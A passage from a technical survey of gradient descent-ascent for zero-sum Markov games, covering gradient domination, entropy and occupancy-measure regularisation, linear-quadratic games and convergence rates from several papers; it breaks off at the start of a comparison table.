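Zhou also uses a hidden chain, but hides it with noise. Each link can be detected only through a y-gradient of order ε/√κ. A noisy gradient can be zero most of the time and proportionally larger on rare occasions, so that it is still correct on average. With variance σ², the nonzero value appears about once in κσ²/ε² evaluations. The chain has order LΔ/ε² links, so the noise term is of order κLΔσ²/ε⁴. An existing method, SAPD+, achieves this order when σ ≥ ε, under a slightly different measure of the starting gap and with the Moreau envelope in place of Φ.

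With L = Δ = 1, κ = 100 and σ = ε = 0.01, the noise terms are 10¹² for GDA, 10⁸ for Smoothed-AGDA and 10⁶ for SAPD+, which needs strong concavity. Zhou's lower bound also applies to PL problems, because they include the strongly concave ones. It doesn't rule out methods for noisy PL problems that improve Smoothed-AGDA's κ² dependence to as little as κ.

### What κ leaves out

All these rates describe the worst function in a class. Two problems with the same condition numbers can behave very differently.

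κ carries no information about the starting point. Where convergence is linear, a starting error ten times larger costs only a fixed number of extra steps, about 83κ_xκ_y² in the GDA bound. Where the target is a stationary point, the number of steps is proportional to Δ, so ten times the gap means ten times the steps.

κ also need not determine the speed near the solution, because μ_x and μ_y may come from regions far away. The function x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y has L = 28, κ_x ≈ 159 and κ_y ≈ 22, so the linear-rate theorem allows about 6.5 million steps per decimal digit of V. Near the origin the function is approximately x² − 14y². With both step sizes at 1/28, each step there multiplies x by 13/14 and takes y almost exactly to zero, so V gains a digit about every 16 steps.

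The condition number κ does not determine whether GDA cycles when r is small. The equal-speed flow can cycle on Mourrat's function, which has finite condition numbers, but it converges on (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y² for every μ > 0, even when a small μ makes the condition number large.

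## When do the conditions hold for policies in a Markov game?

A two-player zero-sum Markov game moves between finitely many states. In each state s, the minimising player picks an action a and the maximising player picks an action b at the same time. The maximising player gains a reward r(s, a, b) between 0 and 1, the minimising player loses the same amount, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). A reward k steps in the future counts γ^k times as much as one now, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. With a single state, this is a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, and with a single player it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

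### Policies and values

A policy is a table of probabilities. The minimising player chooses action a in state s with probability x(a|s), and the maximising player chooses b with probability y(b|s). The value of the game under these policies, f(x, y), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a starting state drawn from ρ. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a Nash equilibrium always exists.

The visitation distribution records how much of the discounted time the game spends in each state:

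d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k · Pr(state s at step k).

The vector d depends on both policies, and its entries add up to 1. The k = 0 term alone contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s), so d(s) is at least (1 − γ)ρ_min.

Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, review two ways to turn a policy into variables for a gradient method. Under direct parameterisation, the variables are the probabilities themselves, so each gradient step needs a projection back to valid distributions. Under softmax parameterisation, the variables form a free table θ, and

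y(b|s) = e^(θ(s,b)) / Σ_b′ e^(θ(s,b′)).

This removes the constraints and extends to neural networks, which then compute θ. But no finite θ gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### A value that is neither convex nor concave

Take a game with three states. In the first, the gate, the maximising player enters a room with probability p and otherwise goes to the end state, where nothing more happens. In the room, both players choose heads or tails. The reward is 1 if they match, and the game then ends. Suppose that the minimising player always chooses heads, and let q be the probability that the maximising player does too. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/3 for each state,

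f = q(1 + 0.9p)/3.

The function f is neither convex nor concave. Like the reward pq for two correct choices in a row, it curves upwards along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and downwards along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

The example also shows why ρ must give every state positive probability. If the game always started at the gate, f would be 0.9pq, whose gradient is zero at p = q = 0 although the maximum is 0.9. At that point the player never enters the room, so changing q alone doesn't affect f, and entering would earn nothing, so changing p alone doesn't either.

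### One player against a fixed opponent

If x stays fixed, the maximising player faces a Markov decision process. When ρ_min > 0, every stationary point of the value in y is a global maximum, even though the value is not concave in y.

Let A(s, b) be the advantage of action b, the expected gain from choosing b once in state s and then returning to y, compared with following y throughout. Let y* be a best response, with visitation distribution d*. The amount that the player can still gain is

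f(x, y*) − f(x, y) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d*(s) Σ_b y*(b|s) A(s, b) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d*(s) max_b A(s, b).

Now consider the first-order gain, the largest value of ∇_y f·(w − y) over all policies w. The gradient with respect to y(b|s) is d(s)/(1 − γ) times the expected return from choosing b in s, so the first-order gain is

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d(s) max_b A(s, b).

The two expressions differ only in how they weight the states. Hence

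gap ≤ C × first-order gain, with C = max over s of d*(s)/d(s) ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ρ_min).

This is gradient domination, with the first-order gain replacing the gradient norm because the set is constrained. In the example at p = q = 0, the gap is 0.633 and the first-order gain is 0.333. Their ratio, 1.9, equals the ratio of the two visitation frequencies of the room. The general bound allows a ratio of up to 30.

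Kalogiannis and colleagues state the inequality for both players in the form

first-order gain ≥ ((1 − γ)ρ_min/(2√2)) × gap.

With γ = 0.9 and ρ_min = 0.5, their constant is about 0.018, and the bound from visitation frequencies is 0.05. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) uses the frequency ratio itself, which can be much smaller than its worst case. For example, the ratio is 1 for every γ in a one-state game.

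A stationary pair, where neither player has a first-order gain, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as under two-sided PL. More generally, if neither player's first-order gain exceeds ε, then neither can gain more than Cε by changing its policy.

### Matching pennies

Consider the room on its own as a one-state game that the players play once. If x and y are the probabilities of heads,

f(x, y) = ½ + 2(x − ½)(y − ½).

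Apart from a shift and a factor of 2, this is the function xy on a square. As in the earlier example with y in [−1, 1], the QG and proximal PL constants shrink to zero as x approaches its equilibrium value, here ½. But gradient domination still holds. If x = ½ + u with a small u > 0, the maximising player's gap is 2u(1 − y), which equals its first-order gain, so the inequality holds with C = 1.

Softmax parameterisation makes the problem worse. With y = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient in θ is 2u·y(1 − y), which vanishes near the worst response, y = 0, as well as near the best. Cen and Chi report that even without an opponent, in some decision processes, softmax gradient ascent needs a number of steps doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ) to come within 0.15 of the optimal value.

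### Entropy regularisation

A regulariser adds the missing curvature. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace the reward at each step with

r(s, a, b) − τ log y(b|s) + τ log x(a|s).

On average, the second term rewards the maximising player with τ times the entropy of its choice in the current state, and the third does the same for the minimising player, so both have a reason to randomise. The new value is denoted f_τ. In matching pennies, the best response becomes y = 1/(1 + e^(−2u/τ)) instead of jumping from tails to heads as x crosses ½. At τ = 0.1, y changes at most five times as fast as x.

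Entropy does not make the value concave in general. Cen and Chi note that this would take an unreasonably large τ. It does give QG in the policy. If y_τ is the best response to x, then

f_τ(x, y_τ) − f_τ(x, y) = (τ/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d(s) KL(y(·|s) ‖ y_τ(·|s)),

where d is the visitation distribution under x and y, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is at least the squared distance between them, and d(s) is at least (1 − γ)ρ_min, so the gap is at least τρ_min‖y − y_τ‖². Zeng and colleagues state the bound with the slightly smaller constant τρ_min/(2 log 2). In the notation of QG, this is μ_Q = τρ_min/log 2, which holds for every policy of either player. It also makes the best response unique.

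The PL-type inequality is weaker. Let m be the smallest probability in the table y. For the gradient with respect to the softmax variables θ, Zeng and colleagues prove

‖∇_θ f_τ‖² ≥ (2(1 − γ)τρ_min² m²/|S|) × gap,

where |S| is the number of states. The minimising player satisfies the same inequality with its own smallest probability.

The factor m² comes from the softmax gradient, whose entry for action b in state s is

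d(s) y(b|s) A_τ(s, b)/(1 − γ),

where A_τ is the advantage with the entropy terms included. An action that the player almost never chooses has almost no gradient, however large its advantage. The gap, by contrast, can depend on exactly that action. It is at most

(1/(2τ(1 − γ))) Σ_s d*(s) max_b A_τ(s, b)².

Combining these two facts with d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)ρ_min gives the inequality, even without |S| in the denominator.

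Consider a game with two states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9, ρ_min = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, and suppose that no probability is below 0.1. The coefficient in front of the gap is

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01/2 = 2.5·10⁻⁵,

so the PL constant is half of that, μ = 1.25·10⁻⁵. Zeng and colleagues bound the smoothness constant of the unregularised value by 8/(1 − γ)³ = 8,000 and that of each entropy term by about 9,500, which τ multiplies by 0.1. Together these give L ≈ 9,900 and κ = L/μ ≈ 8·10⁸. The GDA bound for two-sided PL functions, of order κ_xκ_y², would then be about 5·10²⁶. If the smallest probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, κ would be a hundred times larger.

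### Why this is not a uniform PL condition

For softmax policies, no single PL constant works for all θ. PL implies QG, so the gap would have to grow at least like the squared distance to the solution. But θ can move arbitrarily far from the solution, with θ(s, b) going to −∞ for some action b, while the regularised gap stays bounded. The same argument applies to any bounded regulariser.

In matching pennies, the constant shrinks quickly as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. If the opponent plays heads half the time and τ = 0.1, the best response is also to play heads with probability y = ½. At y = 0.1, half the squared gradient in the single variable θ is 0.0053 times the gap. At y = 0.001, it is only 3.5·10⁻⁶ times the gap, because the gradient is almost 30 times smaller while the gap is less than twice as large.

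Such probabilities can easily arise. The best response under entropy regularisation makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value. At τ = 0.1, an action that is worse by 1 is about 22,000 times less likely than the best one. A proof of linear convergence therefore has to show that the probabilities stay above some positive level throughout the run. Zeng and colleagues point out a second weakness, which is that the constant contains a factor of τ, and τ has to shrink if the goal is to solve the original game.

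In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) study how a designer can set rewards to influence two competing players. They prove that the equilibrium is unique for any regulariser that, in every state, is strongly convex in one player's probabilities and strongly concave in the other's. For softmax policies with entropy regularisation, they also prove a PL inequality for the duality gap, but its constant is again not uniform.

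Even with direct parameterisation, the entropy term prevents f_τ from being L-smooth on the set of policies, because the derivative of −y log y goes to infinity as y goes to 0.

### Hidden convexity

A change of variables avoids the problem. The occupancy measure of the maximising player is

λ(s, b) = d(s) y(b|s),

the share of discounted time that it spends in state s choosing b. If x stays fixed, the value is linear in λ:

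f(x, y) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,b} λ(s, b) r_x(s, b),

where r_x(s, b) is the expected reward against x. In the gate example, the formula q(1 + 0.9p)/3 becomes 10·λ(room, heads). The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set, because they are the non-negative solutions of linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state. The value is thus a nonconcave function of y but a linear function of λ, and dividing λ(s, b) by d(s) recovers y. Optimisers describe such functions as hidden convex or hidden concave.

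The inverse map must not stretch distances too much. Take two policies y and y′ against the same x, and let δ_s be the vector of differences λ(s, ·) − λ′(s, ·). Then

d(s)(y(·|s) − y′(·|s)) = δ_s − (sum of the entries of δ_s)·y′(·|s).

The right side is at most √B times as long as δ_s if the player has B actions, and d(s) is at least (1 − γ)ρ_min. Kalogiannis and colleagues use the factor 2 instead of √B, which is safe for up to four actions:

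‖y − y′‖ ≤ (1/c)‖λ − λ′‖, with c = (1 − γ)ρ_min/2.

The set of occupancy measures has diameter at most √2, so the general result for functions that are convex after a change of variables gives gradient domination with C = √2/c. The constant (1 − γ)ρ_min/(2√2) comes from this bound.

The method updates policies and uses occupancy measures only in the analysis. If GDA ran on the occupancy measures directly, the players would not have separate constraint sets, because the occupancy measures available to one player depend on the other's policy.

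### Regularising the occupancy measure

Kalogiannis and colleagues subtract (τ/2)‖λ‖² from the payoff of the maximising player, with the payoff measured per step, as (1 − γ)f. For every fixed x, the result is τ-strongly concave in λ. At the best response y* this means that the gap is at least (τ/2)‖λ − λ*‖², and the bound on the inverse map turns this into QG:

gap ≥ (c²τ/2)‖y − y*‖², so μ_Q = c²τ = τ(1 − γ)²ρ_min²/4.

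Proximal PL also holds, for the following reason. Move a fraction α of the way from λ to λ* and let w be the corresponding policy. With Δ = ‖λ − λ*‖, three facts hold:

1. By strong concavity, the payoff rises by at least α·gap + (τ/2)α(1 − α)Δ².
2. The policy moves by at most αΔ/c.
3. By L-smoothness, the linear prediction of the rise, minus (L/2)‖w − y‖², is at least the actual rise minus L‖w − y‖².

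The quantity D in the definition of proximal PL is 2L times the best predicted rise, after the quadratic penalty, over all policies. So

D/(2L) ≥ α·gap + [(τ/2)α(1 − α) − Lα²/c²]Δ².

The bracket is zero at α = c²τ/(2L + c²τ), which gives ½D ≥ Lα·gap. This is proximal PL with a constant of about c²τ/2 when c²τ is small compared with L. The constant does not depend on x, y or any minimum probability. Kalogiannis and colleagues get a weaker constant, c⁴τ²/L up to a numerical factor, because their derivation goes through two intermediate conditions.

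In the example with γ = 0.9, ρ_min = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, c is 0.025, the QG constant is 6.25·10⁻⁵ and the proximal PL constant is about 3.1·10⁻⁵. Cen and Chi give the smoothness constant of one player's value as 2γB/(1 − γ)³, which is 360 with two actions and payoffs measured per step. The condition number is therefore around 10⁷, not counting the regulariser's own curvature. This is still large, but it applies to the whole set of policies.

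Both constants worsen quickly with long horizons and rare states. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, c² falls by a factor of 100. If the starting state is drawn uniformly from 100 states instead of two, c² falls by a factor of 2,500.

### Regularising both players

The regulariser of Kalogiannis and colleagues, −(τ/2)‖λ‖², gives proximal PL on the maximising side only. Its size depends on how often the game visits each state, which the minimising player also influences. For a fixed y, it is concave in the minimising player's occupancy measure, so it can break the hidden convexity on that side. Their analysis treats this as an error of order τ in the minimising player's gradient.

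Adding the mirror-image term for the minimising player does not fix this. Suppose y is deterministic and the minimising player has two actions in each state, with occupancies λ₁(s) and λ₂(s). The two quadratic terms then sum to −τ Σ_s λ₁(s)λ₂(s), which is not convex. For their two-sided theorem, Kalogiannis and colleagues instead assume that both players' payoffs already have the hidden curvature.

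A regulariser that acts state by state avoids the conflict. Replace the reward with

r(s, a, b) − (τ/2)‖y(·|s)‖² + (τ/2)‖x(·|s)‖².

When x is fixed, the last term is an extra reward for being in state s, so it is linear in the maximising player's occupancy measure. Entropy has the same property. The player's own term becomes −(τ/2) Σ_s ‖λ(s, ·)‖²/d(s), which is concave.

The argument for proximal PL needs only small changes. With δ = (1 − γ)ρ_min, moving a fraction α of the way from λ to λ* moves the policy in each state along the segment from y to y* by at most a fraction α/δ. The payoff exceeds the straight-line interpolation by at least (τ/2)α(1 − α)δ‖y − y*‖². The same choice of α as before gives proximal PL with a constant of about τδ³/2, and QG holds with τδ. By symmetry, both bounds also hold for the minimising player. With this regulariser and direct parameterisation, every Markov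 game with ρ_min > 0 therefore satisfies two-sided proximal PL with uniform constants.

The next table compares the regularisers for payoffs per step. The numbers are for γ = 0.9, ρ_min = 0.5, τ = 0.1, two states and two actions.

| Regulariser | Variables | QG constant in the policy | PL-type constant | Uniform PL? | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | probabilities | 0 | 0 | no | – |
| entropy | softmax | τδ/log 2 = 0.0072 | (1 − γ)τδρ_min m²/\|S\| = 1.25·10⁻⁶ at m = 0.1 | no | both |
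| squared occupancy measure | probabilities | τδ²/4 = 6.25·10⁻⁵ | about τδ²/8 = 3.1·10⁻⁵ | yes | the maximising player |
| squared probabilities, state by state | probabilities | τδ = 0.005 | about τδ³/2 = 6.3·10⁻⁶ | yes | both |

### Payoffs that do not add up over time

Hidden convexity can hold even when the payoff is not a sum of rewards. In a convex Markov game, each player's payoff can be any concave function of its occupancy measure. For example, a player may maximise the entropy of its visits to visit all states equally often, or keep its occupancy measure close to an expert's to imitate the expert.

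Dynamic programming fails in such games. In an ordinary Markov game, a player can compute the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. If the payoff is the entropy of the state visits, a visit to a state is worth more when the player rarely goes there at other times, so the state has no fixed value. Methods that compute a value for each state and solve a small matrix game there therefore don't apply.

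Gradient domination survives. Barakat and colleagues prove it for any number of players by reducing the problem to an ordinary decision process. A concave payoff F lies below its tangents, so

F(λ′) − F(λ) ≤ ∇F(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

The right side is the difference in value between two policies in a decision process whose rewards are the entries of ∇F(λ), so the single-player bound applies to it. Each payoff is assumed to be jointly concave in all players' occupancy measures, because one player's policy also affects how often the others visit each state.

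Gradient domination implies that a Nash equilibrium exists. Projected gradient steps for all players define a continuous map from the set of policies to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has a fixed point, and gradient domination makes every fixed point an equilibrium. The classical proof for Markov games needs each player's set of best responses to be convex, which can fail when a player's payoff is not a sum of rewards over time.

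### Linear-quadratic games

Some Markov games have continuous states and actions. In a zero-sum linear-quadratic game, the state is a vector s that evolves as

s_{t+1} = As_t + Bu_t + Cv_t,

where the minimising player chooses u and the maximising player chooses v. The minimising player's cost is the expected sum of sᵀQs + uᵀR_u u − vᵀR_v v over all steps, with positive definite matrices Q, R_u and R_v and no discounting. Engineers use these games to design controllers that withstand the worst disturbance v. The policies are matrices K and M, with u = −Ks and v = −Ms.

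Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, show that the cost can be nonconvex in K and nonconcave in M. If M stays fixed, the minimising player faces a linear-quadratic regulator, the single-player version of the problem, with dynamics A − CM and state cost Q − MᵀR_v M. If this state cost is positive definite, the regulator has no false stationary points and satisfies gradient domination over the matrices K that stabilise the system. Gradient domination therefore holds on the minimising side, for M in the region

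Q − MᵀR_v M ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite.

A scalar example shows what can go wrong outside the region. Let A = 2, B = C = Q = R_u = 1 and R_v = 4, and fix M = 1, so that Q − MᵀR_v M = −3. The next state is (1 − K)s, and from s = 1 the total cost is

(K² − 3)/(1 − (1 − K)²).

As K falls towards 0, the state decays more slowly while each step adds a cost of about −3, so the total cost goes to −∞. The minimising player therefore has no best response, and neither gradient domination nor PL can hold.

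The maximising side has no comparable guarantee for every stabilising K. If K leaves the system barely stable, the maximising player can make it unstable with a small M and drive the cost to infinity. Zhang and colleagues therefore reverse the order of play. Their algorithms solve the minimising player's problem for the current M, then take a gradient step in M and project M to keep the system stable. They also prove that a stabilising pair (K, M) is the Nash equilibrium if both gradients are zero, the initial state varies in every direction, and two matrices in the cost formula are non-degenerate.

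Chao and Etesami show that a linear-quadratic game satisfies their n-sided PL condition if each player minimises its own cost, with positive weights on the state and on its own control. The result also requires bounded policy matrices and an initial state whose covariance has full rank. The zero-sum game violates the assumption of positive weights because its weight on v is negative.

Even with one player, a single PL constant may exist only if the gain matrices are bounded. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) contrasts discrete-time regulators, where policy optimisation converges exponentially from every stabilising start, with continuous-time ones, where the exponential rate vanishes for distant starting gains. The scalar system ds/dt = As + u with u = −Ks shows why. Its cost from s = 1 is (Q + K²)/(2(K − A)). As K grows, the slope of this cost approaches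 ½ while the gap to the optimal cost grows without limit, so no single PL constant covers all stabilising K.

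## How fast does gradient descent-ascent solve a regularised Markov game, and the original one?

Every Markov game with ρ_min > 0 satisfies gradient domination for both players, even without a regulariser. That is enough to prove convergence, but only with tiny step sizes and not for the last iterate. A regulariser gives much better rates, but the players then solve a slightly different game.

### Policy gradient without a regulariser

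Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied players who learn independently, each seeing the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the opponent's action. The game stops at each step with probability at least ζ > 0, in place of discounting rewards.

After each game, each player adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions it chose and multiplies the sum by its total reward. This gradient estimate, called REINFORCE, is correct on average. To keep the estimate's variance bounded, each player also picks a random action with a small fixed probability. Both players then take a projected gradient step at the same time, so the method is simultaneous GDA with noisy gradients.

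Their theorem uses step sizes η_x of order ε^10.5 and η_y of order ε⁶. The average of Φ(x_t) over the run is then at most Φ* + ε in expectation. The number of games needed is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ζ, the numbers of states and actions, and a coefficient that measures how much more often best responses visit a state than the game starts there.

The proof follows the earlier argument for functions that are concave in y. Because Φ may not be differentiable everywhere, Daskalakis and colleagues bound the gradient of its Moreau envelope. They use gradient domination in y in place of concavity, and gradient domination in x to show that a small envelope gradient implies a small gap Φ(x) − Φ*.

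The guarantee applies only to the minimising player's policy, at an iterate drawn at random from the run. A second run with the roles exchanged gives a policy for the other player. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether the last iterate converges.

They did not try to optimise the exponents, and the resulting rate is slow. On average, x moves by at most a constant times η_x in each game, so covering a fixed distance takes order ε^(−10.5) games. For ε = 0.1 this is about 3·10¹⁰ games.

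### A fixed entropy regulariser

Zeng and colleagues add the entropy regulariser with weight τ and run alternating GDA on the softmax variables, using exact gradients. Their maximising player takes the smaller steps, but swapping the roles to match the earlier sections makes no substantive difference in a zero-sum game.

Let Φ_τ be the outer function of the regularised value f_τ, with outer gap A = Φ_τ(x) − Φ_τ* and tracking gap B = Φ_τ(x) − f_τ(x, y). The theorem needs a constant c > 0 such that, for every τ > 0, the regularised equilibrium gives every action in every state a probability of at least c. It also needs a good starting point:

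3A_0 + B_0 ≤ ρ_min c²τ/(64 log 2).

The step sizes must satisfy η_y ≤ 1/L and

η_x/η_y ≤ (1 − γ)ρ_min³c²τ²/(152 log 2·|S|L²),

along with some milder limits on η_x. Then, for every k,

3A_k + B_k ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)ρ_min²c²τη_x/(32|S|))^k (3A_0 + B_0).

The error has the same form as the Lyapunov function V in the proof for two-sided PL, but with weight 1/3 on the tracking gap instead of 1/10. The proof for Markov games also needs a positive lower bound on every probability, because the PL constant depends on the smallest one.

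Zeng and colleagues do this by induction. Suppose the bound holds at step k, so that 3A_k + B_k is still below the starting limit. Quadratic growth bounds the squared distance from x_k to its equilibrium policy by 2 log 2/(τρ_min) times A_k. The factor τ in the starting limit cancels the 1/τ, so this squared distance is at most c²/96. The same argument bounds the distance from y_k to its best response and the distance from that best response to the equilibrium policy, which together show that y_k is within about 0.21c of its equilibrium policy.

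Since every equilibrium probability is at least c, every current probability is at least 0.79c. (Zeng and colleagues use the looser value 0.61c.) The PL inequality therefore holds at step k with a known constant, so the error shrinks again and the bound holds at step k + 1.

Near the equilibrium, the regularised game therefore behaves like a two-sided PL function with μ_x and μ_y of order τ. For τ ≤ 1, L does not depend on τ, so κ_x and κ_y are of order 1/τ, and the general bound κ_xκ_y²·log(1/ε) becomes order τ⁻³·log(1/ε). The theorem also gives this power directly, because with η_y = 1/L the largest permitted η_x is of order τ², so each step removes a fraction of the error of order τη_x, or τ³.

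The constants are enormous. In the earlier example with two states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9, ρ_min = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, setting c = 0.1 makes L about 28,600. Then x may move only 7·10⁻¹⁸ times as fast as y, and halving the error takes about 7·10²⁷ steps. The starting error may be at most 1.1·10⁻⁵, although values in this game range up to 10. One step of the proof also incorrectly applies L, which is defined for the softmax variables, to a distance between policies. Correcting this lowers the permitted speed ratio by at most a factor of order c² and does not change the power of τ.

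The assumption on c is also restrictive. As τ goes to 0, the regularised equilibria approach equilibria of the original game, so the assumption requires the original game to have an equilibrium in which both players use every action in every state. If an action is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, its probability in the regularised equilibrium shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, and so does the contraction this proof gives.

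### From the regularised game to the original

Let n be the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n, so summing over discounted time, the regulariser changes the value of any pair of policies by at most τ log n/(1 − γ). Zeng and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from two of their bounds. To solve the original game to accuracy ε, τ must be of order ε, so the number of iterations, which scales as τ⁻³, scales as ε⁻³.

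A one-state game shows the trade-off between bias and speed. Let x and y be the probabilities of heads and let

f(x, y) = 2(x − ½)(y − ¾),

whose equilibrium is x = ½, y = ¾. For simplicity, use the regulariser with squared probabilities, which here adds τ(x − ½)² − τ(y − ½)² up to a constant. It moves the minimising player's equilibrium policy to x = ½ + τ/(4(1 + τ²)). In the original game, an opponent who always plays heads then gains about τ/8 more than the value of the game. Simultaneous GDA with its best equal step size, τ/(2(1 + τ²)), multiplies the squared distance to the regularised equilibrium by 1/(1 + τ²) per step.

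| τ | Extra loss from the bias | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 463 |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00012 | 4.6 million |

The number of steps grows like 1/τ² instead of 1/τ³ because this regularised game is strongly convex-concave, which a general Markov game is not.

Starting with a small τ would also violate the starting condition, so Zeng and colleagues begin with a τ large enough that uniform policies are sufficiently close to the regularised equilibrium, and lower it in stages. Each stage runs GDA until the error has halved, then multiplies τ by a factor slightly below 1. Lowering τ changes the game, which raises the error a little, so the factor must be close enough to 1 that the new error still meets the new starting condition. Once τ is below 1, a stage takes on the order of τ⁻³ steps, so the last stages account for most of the total, which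 is of order ε⁻³.

This order hides another large constant. In the example above, each stage lowers τ by only about five millionths, so the whole run takes about 70,000 times as long as the last stage.

The second schedule lowers τ at every step:

τ_k = τ_0/(k + h)^(1/3), η_x = α_0/(k + h)^(2/3), η_y constant,

where h ≥ 1 delays the decay. After k steps, both gaps in the original game are of order k^(−1/3). This is a last-iterate guarantee, and it again means order ε⁻³ steps.

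The exponent 1/3 follows from the convergence rate at a fixed τ. If τ_k falls like k^(−p), each step can remove a fraction of the error of order τ_k³ = k^(−3p). The induction's bound on the error is proportional to τ_k, so it shrinks by a fraction p/k per step. The error can shrink as fast as this bound only if 3p ≤ 1.

These bounds guarantee less about the fast player than about the slow one. In the regularised game, A = B = 0 implies an equilibrium because best responses are unique, but this fails in the original game. In matching pennies, let x = ½ and y = 1. Every y earns the same against x = ½, so both gaps are zero, yet the minimising player could lower its loss from ½ to 0 by always playing tails. The guarantee therefore covers the slow player's worst-case loss. For the fast player, the proof shows that y stays within a fixed multiple of c from the regularised equilibrium, and this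 distance need not shrink.

One fix is a second run with the roles exchanged, as in the method of Daskalakis and colleagues. The other is to keep running with τ at its final value until A and B are of order ε³. By quadratic growth, y is then within order ε of the regularised equilibrium. Convergence at fixed τ is linear, so this increases the order of the iteration count by only a factor of log(1/ε).

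### What the simulations found

Zeng and colleagues tested the schedule with τ_k = (k + 1)^(−1/3) on a game with two states, two actions per player and γ = 0.9. They chose the rewards so that every action is played with probability at least 0.12 at the equilibrium. The last iterate oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 of the 50,000 steps. Without the regulariser, the last iterate of GDA did not converge. The average of its iterates converged, but more slowly than the last iterate of the regularised method.

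The theorem does not explain this success. Zeng and colleagues used constant step sizes of 0.001 for the slow player and 0.01 for the fast one, a ratio of 1/10. Even at τ = 1, the theorem requires a ratio of at most about 10⁻¹⁵ for this game. The uniform starting policies also had an error more than a thousand times the theorem's limit.

A second game violated the assumption on c. In both states, the maximising player always does better with its second action and the minimising player with its first, so the equilibrium is deterministic. After 50,000 steps, τ is about 0.027, and in the regularised equilibrium the maximising player chooses its worse action with probability about 10⁻³². The method still converged to the right policies, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be an artefact of their proof.

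This is weak evidence because the game is easy. GDA also converged on it without a regulariser and without oscillating, since neither player's gradient ever changes sign. A harder test would include some actions that the players must randomise over and one that they should never use.

### Convex Markov games

Kalogiannis and colleagues ran such a test for a different method. The proximal PL constant of their regularised game does not depend on the smallest probability, so their theorems, which also cover convex Markov games, need no assumption like the one on c.

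They analyse alternating GDA and a nested method that takes many ascent steps per descent step, both with projected steps and sampled gradients. To reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, alternating GDA needs order ε⁻⁶ iterations and the nested method order ε^(−11/2). Both guarantees are for the best iterate of the run.

Since τ is of order ε, the QG constant is of order ε and the proximal PL constant is of order ε², so κ_y is of order ε⁻². Alternating GDA needs order κ_y²/ε² steps to reach a nearly stationary point, which is order ε⁻⁶. By gradient domination, this point is also an approximate equilibrium.

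For the nested method, the outer function has a smoothness constant of order 1/√(μ_yμ_Q), or ε^(−3/2), so the method takes order ε^(−3.5) outer steps. Each outer step needs order κ_y = ε⁻² ascent steps, up to a logarithm. The nested method has the better bound because its proof, unlike the one for alternating GDA, uses the separate QG constant.

The earlier direct derivation of proximal PL gives a constant of order τ instead of τ². With this constant, κ_y is of order 1/ε, and both bounds fall to order ε⁻⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

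Iteration counts also leave out how many trajectories each iteration samples. With the batch sizes in Kalogiannis and colleagues' general theorem for alternating GDA, each iteration needs order κ_y²/ε² = ε⁻⁶ trajectories, for a total of order ε⁻¹². The method of Daskalakis and colleagues uses one trajectory per iteration, so comparing only iterations makes Kalogiannis and colleagues' method look more efficient than it is.

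If each player's payoff is already strongly concave in their own occupancy measure, the game can be solved without a regulariser, which would add bias. Both algorithms then reach accuracy ε within order log(1/ε) iterations, and for alternating GDA this holds for the last iterate in expectation. Ordinary Markov games do not meet this condition, because their payoffs are linear in the occupancy measure.

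Adding squared probabilities state by state, however, makes every ordinary Markov game with ρ_min > 0 satisfy two-sided proximal PL with constants of order τ. For such functions, a general theorem of Kalogiannis and colleagues bounds alternating GDA at order κ_xκ_y²·log(1/ε) steps. Combining the two results and setting τ to order ε gives order ε⁻³·log(1/ε) steps with exact gradients. This matches the exponent of Zeng and colleagues without assuming a good starting point or an equilibrium that uses every action.

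Kalogiannis and colleagues tested their methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is worse than the others. The state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so there are 16 states. At equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among the first three actions and never play the fourth. Over 100 random starts, the amount the players could gain by deviating fell quickly and then levelled off at a small positive value, which is the bias from the regulariser. A larger regularisation weight τ made the fall faster and the final value higher. In the nested method, 100 inner steps gave a steadier decline than 10.

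Both players used a step size of 0.1, although the theorem for alternating GDA requires a step-size ratio of order κ_y². As in the simulations of Zeng and colleagues, the game tested was much easier than the worst case, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the exponents are tight.

### Alternating and simultaneous updates

The table lists the rates for the original game, including cases where no regulariser is needed. The last column sets ε = 0.01 and all other constants to 1.

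| Method | Updates | Iterations | Guarantee covers | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
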